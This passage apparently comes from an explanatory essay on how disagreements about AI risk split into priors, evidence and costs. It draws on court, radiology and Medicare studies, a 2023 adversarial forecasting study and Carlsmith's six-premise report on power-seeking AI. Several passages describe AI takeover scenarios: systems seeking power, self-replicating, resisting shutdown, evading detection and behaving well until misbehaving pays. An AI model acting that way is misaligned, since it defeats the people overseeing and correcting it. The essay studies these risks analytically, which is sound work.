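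With nine justices voting on the same case, it becomes possible to separate each justice's threshold from the quality of their information. If the law favours the plaintiff, all nine tend to see stronger arguments on that side, so their votes are correlated. A justice who almost always votes one way probably has an extreme threshold. One who votes both ways but is often in the minority probably has poor information. Nine votes can form 512 patterns, and the basic version of the model has only 19 unknown numbers to estimate from how often each pattern occurs.

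In economic cases between private parties in the 1994–2004 court, for example, Justice Stevens is estimated to have needed a 63% probability that the law favoured the plaintiff before voting that way, and Justice Breyer 47%. Breyer's information was also more precise. Across the whole period, information about the particular case changed a justice's initial leaning about 44% of the time, with 38% for basic rights and 48% for economic cases.

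These results depend on the assumption that all the justices have the same prior in a given case. When Iaryczower and Shum let priors differ between justices, the estimates were poorly behaved. They attributed this to the difficulty of distinguishing a change in a justice's prior from a change in the probability of voting for the plaintiff. So a justice who started with a different prior would appear in the results as one with a different threshold. That assumption is unsuitable for finding out whether a dispute about AI comes from priors or costs, because it rules out different priors from the start.

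The estimates for Justice Scalia in basic-rights cases illustrate this. The threshold was 0.45 when both parties were private, 0.76 when the US government was the plaintiff and 0.26 when it was the defendant. The estimated prior rose and fell with the threshold, at 0.57, 0.78 and 0.36 respectively. The prior odds are 1.6, 1.1 and 1.6 times the threshold odds, although the threshold odds vary by a factor of nine. One would expect this pattern if the votes determine this ratio much more precisely than they determine the prior or the threshold.

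The court also picks which cases to hear, and Iaryczower and Shum could not separate the justices' prior beliefs from the effect of that selection. A similar problem arises when an AI company chooses which test results to publish. A reader who sees mostly reassuring results can't tell whether the models are safe or the company withheld worrying results.

The court data also show pairs of justices swapping sides from one case to another, which should not happen if they shared all their information and differed only in their thresholds. In 41 similar basic-rights cases, 34 of the 36 pairs did so at some point. The nine justices heard the same arguments and could discuss them, but they still judged the cases differently. FORRT's *The Value of Information in the Court*, a database entry on attempts to reproduce the study, lists one re-estimation, from 2015, and classes the results as computationally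 reproducible but with "robustness challenges".

Radiologists provide a more direct test, because later records can show when they were wrong. Researchers have usually assumed that professionals who treat similar cases differently have different preferences. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) also allowed for differences in skill when studying how radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so on average each radiologist saw similar patients.

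The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If they had differed from the others only in caution, they would have missed fewer, which suggests that they were worse at reading the images. In the estimated model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Radiologists also regard a missed pneumonia as worse than an unnecessary diagnosis, so it makes sense for the less skilled ones to diagnose more of the doubtful cases. To an outsider, they seem more worried about missing the disease, when in fact they are less able to see it. Similarly, an AI tester who raises the alarm about every model might be cautious or might have a poor test.

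This method only works when the truth comes out often enough to count the errors. That may be possible for narrow questions about AI, such as whether a reported jailbreak works on the released version of a model, but not for existential catastrophe.

Another way to separate the parts is to ask about them directly. US spending on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, varies nearly twofold between areas after adjusting for prices. A region could spend more because its patients want more treatment, because its doctors earn more by providing it, or because its doctors believe more strongly that it works. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) compared these explanations using surveys in which doctors said how they would treat patients described in short written cases. Every doctor judged the same hypothetical patients, so differences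 between real patients couldn't explain differences in the answers. The surveys, which included 598 complete responses from cardiologists, also asked doctors about financial and professional pressures, and a separate survey asked Medicare patients what care they would want.

Cutler and colleagues call doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended intensive care beyond what clinical guidelines supported, and "comforters" if they consistently recommended palliative care for the very ill. Across 74 regions, the shares of cowboys and comforters, together with how often doctors asked patients to return for routine visits, explained roughly 60% of the variation in end-of-life spending. Patients' preferences explained much less. The researchers estimate that doctors' beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence account for 35% of Medicare's end-of-life spending and 12% of its spending on heart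 attack patients.

However, some of what Cutler and colleagues label as doctors' beliefs may be something else. They treat the survey answers as "all in" measures that may already include the effects of money and workplace pressure. Adding direct measures of those pressures explained little more of the spending, which fits that reading. The surveys alone also can't show whether a doctor who recommends more treatment is more skilled or overconfident, so the study compared the quality of care that patients received. A survey of AI researchers that asked only for a probability of catastrophe would have the same weakness, since a wish for regulation or a fear of it could affect a respondent's answer.

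### The smallest set of questions

Seven questions are enough to apply the rule to a dispute about one AI system. Two establish what the dispute is about, and the other five have numerical answers. Here is how Ruth and Daniel might answer them for the Gemini 4 Neon test, in a version of their dispute where they agree on almost everything.

| Question | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen, and by when? | By the end of 2030, someone uses the model's help in an attempted biological attack | Same |
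| How probable did that seem before the test? | 2% | 2% |
| If it is going to happen, how probable was a test result this bad? | 50% | 50% |
| If it isn't, how probable was a test result this bad? | 10% | 25% |
| What action is under discussion? | A three-month delay | Same |
| How bad is a needless delay? | 1 | 1 |
| How bad is a missed danger? | 20 | 20 |

Ruth's likelihood ratio is 5 and Daniel's is 2, so her odds after the test are 0.102 and his are 0.041. Of the two, only her odds are above the 0.05 bar they both use. They disagree on just the fourth question, how often a model that never contributes to an attack would do this badly on the test. They could look at the break rates of earlier models, but, as Mazur warns, an attempted attack that nobody discovered would make a dangerous model look harmless.

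It helps to ask people for the likelihood ratio as two probabilities, how likely the evidence would be if the AI were dangerous and how likely if it were not, because they often think only about the first. To learn how they weigh the costs, "How many needless delays would you accept to prevent one attempted attack?" is a better question than "How bad is a missed danger?" because it gets the ratio of the costs from a choice people can picture.

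Ruth and Daniel should also give their verdicts, as a check on the numbers. If Daniel's answers imply "not dangerous" but he still wants a delay, he may have misjudged one of them, or he may object to the release for a reason the rule leaves out. For example, he might think that a company has no right to impose even a small risk on people who never agreed to it.

Sometimes the answers differ in the first row. In one version of their dispute, Ruth's prior was 2% and Daniel's was 0.5%, which accounted for the whole gap of 0.61 bans between their margins. But if Daniel was thinking about the next year and Ruth about the next four, they may not disagree at all, because a danger with a 0.5% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance of happening within four years.

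## What 22 forecasters found when they searched for their cruxes

Ruth, Daniel and the others are invented. The closest real case is a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which 22 people spent April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed about AI risk and recording their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study and released the full report in March 2024. A version titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

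The 2023 study followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events, usually a year or two ahead. The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. Some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, blamed the format. Alexander doubted that the participants had spent long enough on AI to absorb the arguments, and the study was partly a test of that complaint.

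### Two camps and eight weeks

The eleven members of the skeptical camp were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning. For the concerned camp, the researchers sought eleven people they expected to put the risk above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

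Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world GDP stayed under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population under a million, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp. Each summarised the other's view, then they looked for cruxes together. Moderators from the research team ran about 35 of these calls. The skeptics also had homework, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned camp.

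The researchers and participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each. They then wrote more careful versions of the most promising ones, and participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, participants gave the chance of a yes and the chance of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes.

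### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Measured in log odds, it shrank by only 8%, from 2.52 bans to 2.32. Much of the movement had causes other than the discussions, so even the 8% figure overstates their effect.

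Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

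Researchers who try this method in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement: the camps might not have engaged with each other's arguments, they might expect different things to happen by 2030, they might expect different things in the longer run, or they might see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

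### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each camp's own arguments with the other camp's account of them. Both camps said the skeptics thought that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone was hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Both said the concerned camp thought that progress was fast, that aligning AI (getting it to pursue the goals people intend) was an unsolved problem, and that competition would make companies careless.

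The concerned camp also argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, pointed out that the skeptics left this argument out of their account of the concerned camp's views. The omission matters because the argument reverses the skeptics' main one. The skeptics get a small risk by multiplying the chances of each thing that has to go wrong, but multiplying the chances of each thing that has to go right gives a small chance of survival, and so a large risk.

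Rosenberg and colleagues call their results moderate evidence against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, which seems fair. People can list an opponent's arguments without fully appreciating their strength, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But 80 hours is far more than most people will ever spend on the question, and the skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

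### How much one answer is worth to one person

To test whether the camps disagreed because of what they expected by 2030, the researchers scored cruxes on two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts.

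Two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, illustrate how cruxes work. Blake was a skeptic, while Yael was in the concerned camp. They considered the earlier METR question of whether testers would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
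| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Participants gave the first three numbers, and the researchers calculated the last one. Like Ruth's, Yael's forecasts must average to her current probability, 22.9%, when weighted by the chance of each answer. A yes contributes 0.315 × 30.5, or 9.6 points. The other 13.3 points must come from a no, which has a 68.5% chance, so her forecast after a no is 13.3 / 0.685, or 19.4%.

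The study measured the value of each answer with the log score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the evaluators find these abilities, Yael expects moving from 22.9% to 30.5% to improve her score by 0.0066. If they don't, she expects moving to 19.4% to improve it by 0.0016. Weighting the two gains by their chances gives a value of information of 0.0032.

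That number means little alone, so the researchers compared it with the most any question could be worth, which is the value of learning from a reliable oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. For Yael that maximum is 0.234, so the METR question is worth 1.35% of it. Blake's maximum is much lower, about 0.006, because Blake is already 99.8% sure of the answer, and the METR question is worth only about 0.01% of that.

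A question can also be useless as a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, its page of data and code for the study, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She thought there was a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her 3% estimate would stay the same whether or not it happened.

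### How much one answer is worth to a pair

Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart. If the evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the gap grows to 30.3 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake only slightly more. If they don't, it falls to 19.2 points.

Averaging these two gaps requires a single probability for the finding, and Blake and Yael disagree about that as well. The researchers took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of Blake and Yael's odds, 0.176 and 0.460, which gives 0.285, a probability of 22.2%. The result depends on how one measures the gap.

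| Measure of the gap | Now | If yes | If no | Expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 4.6% |
| Log score (the study's measure) | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 5.35% |
| Log odds, in bans | 2.17 | 2.30 | 2.09 | 2.13 | 1.7% |

The log-score measure adds what Blake would gain by adopting Yael's forecast if Yael were right to what Yael would gain by adopting Blake's if Blake were right. The 5.35% in this row is the study's best-known result, that its top crux would close about 5% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also express it as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, which they calculated by taking 5.35% off 22.7. Averaging the two gaps directly gives a slightly smaller reduction.

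The gap narrows only if the answer is no. Yael expects her forecast to stay the same on average, since a yes would raise it and a no would lower it. But the pair's combined probability of a yes is 22.2%, lower than her own 31.5%, so by their combined estimate her forecast is more likely to fall than she thinks. If Blake had also put the chance of a yes at 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 percentage points.

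No question can be expected to bring two people closer together, on the study's measure, unless they disagree about what its answer will be. Riley, who was in the concerned camp, gave the METR finding a 55% chance, and the skeptic Flint gave it 1%. For those two, the question would close 23% of the gap. A good convergent crux is therefore a short-term prediction that the camps disagree about and that both think matters to the long-term one. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a case where this works almost perfectly. Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and almost 0% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, which they would know by 2030.

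### The questions that mattered, and to whom

The METR question was the best convergent crux. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, this question, in its ten-minute or hour-long version, would do more than any other to narrow the gap between them. The next best question, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without asking permission, ranked first for seven pairs.

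The median skeptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The most likely outcome is therefore that there is no such finding by 2030 and the concerned group slightly lowers its estimate of the risk, from 25% to about 23%. The skeptics would become more worried if the finding did come.

The question most likely to widen the gap was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, it would increase disagreement by 10.33% in log-score terms. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers reported this drop and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire's would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Because Claire gave the drop only a 1% chance, the pair's combined probability for it is about 5%, so Riley's estimate would probably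 rise and the gap would widen.

That question was also the most valuable one resolving by 2030 for the concerned camp, worth 2.43% of an oracle to its median member. The skeptics' most valuable question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would give AI extinction at least a 5% chance (1.15%). Each camp would therefore learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. The concerned camp's question was worth nothing to the median skeptic, while the skeptics' question was worth 0.43% of an oracle to the median concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly not deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, something has probably happened that would change yours too.

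Beyond that, the two lists of top questions had nothing in common. The concerned camp's list covered alignment research, the METR finding and war between major powers. The skeptics wanted to know whether anyone was likely to develop technology that could kill everyone, and whether an AI had seized power in some small way, such as by swinging an election. Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either camp, including whether US economic growth would average 4% or more up to 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test models before release.

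Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations about 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement. Their figures support a narrower claim, that no single question they tried would resolve much of it, because they never asked how people would update on several answers at once. If METR finds the three abilities, an AI that rewrites itself is presumably more likely too, and nobody knows how much all 33 answers together would reduce the disagreement. The averaging rule also limits how far skeptics can expect to move, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%.

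### The next thousand years

Both camps thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The skeptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned camp's was 88%. They disagreed about when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned camp's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics said never.

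The skeptics gave several reasons for the wait. AI might master most mental work and still leave a long tail of important tasks to people, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI's physical skills might lag behind its mental ones, and without them it would struggle to gain control of resources. Companies and governments might also choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned camp.

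A participant suggested asking about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The researchers' list of bad outcomes caused by AI included extinction, a halving of the human population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The gap between the camps narrows as the question gets broader.

| Event | Skeptics, median | Concerned, median | Gap in bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 2.3 |
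| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 1.7 |
| Any of the listed bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 0.8 |
| Any of them in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.2 |

So most of the narrowing happens before the horizon gets any longer, just from counting more kinds of harm. The longer horizon does the rest, because the camps expect trouble at different times. The concerned camp put 3% on one of the bad outcomes arriving between 2100 and 2200 and 1% on the eight centuries after that, while the skeptics put 12% and 20%. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers needn't add up.)

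The totals of 30% and 40% are close, but people with similar totals can fear different things, because each total combines very different futures. The skeptics' median for an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, against 12% for the other camp. For a collapse in well-being because people misuse AI, the skeptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%.

The researchers also asked how likely it was that economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070. The concerned camp's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the lowest forecast in the concerned camp was higher than the highest among the skeptics. But if such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about catastrophe and eight less worried, with people from both camps on each side. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that humans had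 learned to control it.

### Differences that go beyond AI

The remaining explanation is that the camps reason differently about the future in general. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned camp started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived, and put more weight on theory. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will continue to live safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

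The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others. It comes from the researchers' reading of forum posts, calls and survey answers, plus the finding that each camp trusts its own kind of expert. Nobody tested whether the participants reason this way about other subjects. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that, without such a test, the concerned camp might be favoring theory only to defend an idea it cherishes. Another suggested that the preference follows from the position, since anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the record. The institute lists the matter as an open question.

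### How far to trust the results

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% applies only to these two groups, not to superforecasters and AI experts in general. With eleven people on each side, one person can shift a median. The researchers also checked their rankings and found that many questions didn't reliably rank above others.

How the forecasters were selected also affects what we can infer from their not being persuaded. In the discussion of the summary, one commenter argued that if careful forecasters spend dozens of hours on an argument and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably weaker than its supporters think. Others replied that these forecasters were in the study because they were already unconvinced. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics answered that the result was still informative, because the skeptics could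 have raised their estimates by a few points after looking more closely. The 2022 tournament somewhat supports the commenter, because its superforecasters weren't chosen for their doubts about AI and they hardly changed their estimates either. But the same reasoning applies to the skeptics' arguments, which persuaded few in the concerned camp.

The funding and recruitment raise a different worry. Open Philanthropy staff suggested members of the concerned camp, and the skeptics did the extra reading and heard from the invited experts. If anything, this should have made the skeptics more concerned, which makes their lack of movement more striking. The recruitment may also have narrowed the range of concerned views they heard.

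Quick answers were unstable. The concerned camp's median probability for the METR finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long version, which had nearly the same wording. After ten minutes, the concerned camp saw AIs killing people in two separate, escalating incidents as a warning sign, and its median forecast if that happened was 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

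The calculated forecasts are another weak point. The researchers never asked people what they would think if the answer to a question were no. They calculated that forecast from three other numbers, so an error in any of the three carries over into it. They threw out 13 sets of forecasts, 2% of the total, because the numbers were logically inconsistent, but this check would have missed milder inconsistencies. Yael's 19.4% is one of the calculated forecasts, and the 5% figure depends on it.

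People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their forecasts. Then, during the study, three of them lowered their forecasts because policymakers were paying attention.

A commenter named Ryan thought the study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of what he expected from AI, because AIs could take control of the world while the economy boomed and plenty of humans survived. By his estimate, someone who saw a 40% chance of existential catastrophe from AI would have entered the study at 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had struggled to write a testable definition of losing humanity's long-term potential, and that its concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse covered enough. It added that the gap stayed large when the question was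 about 60% of humanity dying.

Participants gave probabilities and said how evidence would change them, but the researchers never asked about the third part of a verdict, how bad a needless pause would be compared with a missed catastrophe. The skeptics mentioned much more often than the concerned camp that extreme dangers deserve caution even when they are unlikely. If both camps agreed that a needless pause was a certain fraction as bad as a missed catastrophe, their final medians would lead to opposite verdicts only if that fraction was between about 1/830 and 1/4.

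## Where the starting probabilities come from

The two camps in the 2023 study began 2.5 bans apart and ended 2.3 bans apart, so most of their disagreement existed before they exchanged any arguments. Forecasters often get a starting probability by picking a set of similar past cases, known as a reference class, and counting how often the event happened. For example, an insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down next year counts how many similar houses burned down last year.

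It is hard to decide which past cases are similar to AI. Nobody has records of other civilisations that built machines smarter than themselves, so any base rate for AI (the frequency of the event in a reference class) has to come from other kinds of events. The participants Rosenberg and colleagues brought together used the Industrial Revolution, economic growth after other inventions, old scares about technology such as the Y2K computer bug, and the extinction of species after humans arrived. Wesley, from the concerned camp, observed that different classes give different priors, which is a reason to distrust anyone who starts out extremely confident.

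### A world that changes slowly

The skeptics relied on the idea that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. A crude calculation starts from about 300,000 years of human history without an extinction and assumes a risk of one in 300,000 per year. Over the next 75 years, that gives 0.025%, which is not far from many skeptics' final estimates.

Humanity's record of survival is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. It mostly reflects dangers that were around the whole time, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and AI smarter than people doesn't exist yet. Any record we could observe would also show survival, because if humans had died out, nobody would be here to observe it.

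The skeptics had better support for their view about speed. Blake pointed out that people keep predicting the death of old technologies and underestimating how attached everyone is to them. Ash said that new kinds of product take longer to catch on than people expect. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. For these skeptics, a low probability for 2100 is largely a forecast about timing. Other forecasts about timing can be checked, and some already have been, including some from the 2022 tournament discussed below.

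### What happened to the mammoths

The concerned camp started from the fact that the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents. A related argument is that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, not stronger.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy, calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Human power may owe as much to culture and technology as to individual brains, since a person with no education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Most importantly for Carlsmith, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build AI.

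The starting probability also depends on which species are counted. Mammoths did badly after humans arrived, but mice and cockroaches did fine. Blake remarked that no society has ever tried to wipe out cockroaches, and found it odd to assume that an AI would go to the trouble of wiping out people. People worried about AI usually answered that it wouldn't need to be hostile, because it could destroy humanity as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. Extinctions like the mammoths' also all followed the spread of a single intelligent species, so a long list of them is closer to one observation than to many.

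Most people would give some weight to both classes, and the weights greatly affect their estimates of the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the slow-change class implies a 0.03% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the species class implies 30%. Someone who arrives at the concerned camp's 20% is then giving the species class a weight of about 67%, while someone who arrives at the skeptics' 0.12% is giving it 0.3%.

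On these numbers, the skeptics have to be nearly certain that the species comparison is irrelevant, while the concerned only have to find it more apt than not. If the species class implied a probability of 3%, the skeptics could give it a weight of 3%, which is still very low. But they can fairly reply that there are many frightening analogies, and that a forecaster who gave each one a few percent would have expected the world to end many times by now.

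### Does catastrophe need many steps, or does survival?

Three skeptics said their biggest disagreement with the concerned camp was over the long chain of events needed for extinction. The concerned camp argued that survival also requires a long chain of events. Teshi, a member of the concerned camp, called the skeptics' style of reasoning "default-success" and the concerned camp's "default-failure".

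The choice matters even when everyone is equally confident about each step. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, its probability is 17%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same chances, the probability of catastrophe is 83%. The gap between those forecasts is 1.39 bans, slightly more than the gap between Ana's and Ben's priors.

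The two pictures can't both be right about the same five safeguards, and the dispute is over which one describes humanity's situation. Five locked doors in a row keep a burglar out if any one lock holds, but if all five doors open onto the street, every lock has to hold.

For a single AI system to cause a catastrophe, it seems that several things must all happen. The system has to acquire dangerous goals, avoid detection and then defeat the people trying to stop it, and each requirement lowers the probability. But many companies will build many systems over many years. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

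Skeptics can object that the chances aren't independent, because an early failure would make everyone more careful. Carlsmith gives some support to this, noting that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to cut back on nuclear power and that people have held off from cloning humans. He also describes how this caution could fail to develop with AI. Companies that spend money on caution can lose out to competitors, and a system with long-term aims might behave well until misbehaving was worth the risk, so the early failures might never show up.

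### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to put numbers on such a chain. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or strategy, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them. Each premise is about what happens by 2070 and takes the earlier premises as true:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build these systems.
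2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures: some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
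6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith takes to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is broader than the definition in the 2023 study, because people could lose control and survive.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, ten of them in a form that allows comparison. The estimates ran from 0.00002% to above 77%, with a median just under 3%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, who answered individually, then discussed the questions as a team and made their final updates in May 2023.

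| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
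| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the software engineer both say 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that such systems will exist by 2070. The engineer is fairly sure they will, but expects people to catch the failures while they are small. If both learned that the systems would exist by then, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to about 2.5%.

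### Splitting the gap by premise

Each person's estimate is the product of the probabilities they give the premises, so the gap in bans between two people's estimates is the sum of their gaps on each premise. The table shows this breakdown for Lifland, a reviewer with a high estimate, against two reviewers with low ones, and for Carlsmith against the superforecasters.

| Premise | Lifland vs Thorstad | Lifland vs Garfinkel | Carlsmith vs superforecasters |
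|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | −0.06 | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Incentives | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Alignment difficulty | 2.88 | 0.70 | −0.16 |
| High-impact failures | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Disempowerment | 2.20 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophe | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Total, in bans | 6.13 | 1.87 | 1.39 |

(The first two columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The totals compare probabilities. In odds, which the rule uses, Lifland's lead over each reviewer is about 0.15 bans larger.)

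Two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, account for 83% of the gap between Lifland and Thorstad. Thorstad's figures are so small that adding or removing a zero could change how much each premise contributes, so it is useful to compare Lifland with Garfinkel as well. That gap is spread more evenly across the premises, but alignment difficulty still has the largest share, at 37%.

The superforecasters don't fit this pattern. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving all three together a 42% chance of being true, compared with his 21%. Their overall estimate was low because they expected people to contain the damage. They also gave only 40% to the last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says this premise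 is largely a matter of ethics, which is one reason he doesn't defer to them on it. That part of the gap, 0.38 bans, is arguably a disagreement about how bad the outcome would be, and so belongs with the costs even though it is expressed as a probability.

### Does the chain push the numbers down?

Some of the low totals may come from the method. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. People may also avoid very high probabilities, in which case every extra premise lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so the total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, adds that the chain of premises focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe,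 when the better question is how humanity would reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

The superforecasters' answers suggest the effect is real. Multiplying their medians gives about 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole chain was 1%. Their gap with Carlsmith is 1.39 bans by the first method and about 0.7 by the second. The difference may not all be bias, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of each person's own product. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, while his overall estimate was 65%.

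Carlsmith reasonably replies that using fewer premises, or just guessing the total, can hide how many things have to happen. A forecaster who says "1%" without listing the steps may have forgotten some of them. Estimating both ways at least shows how much the result depends on the method.

### The 2022 tournament

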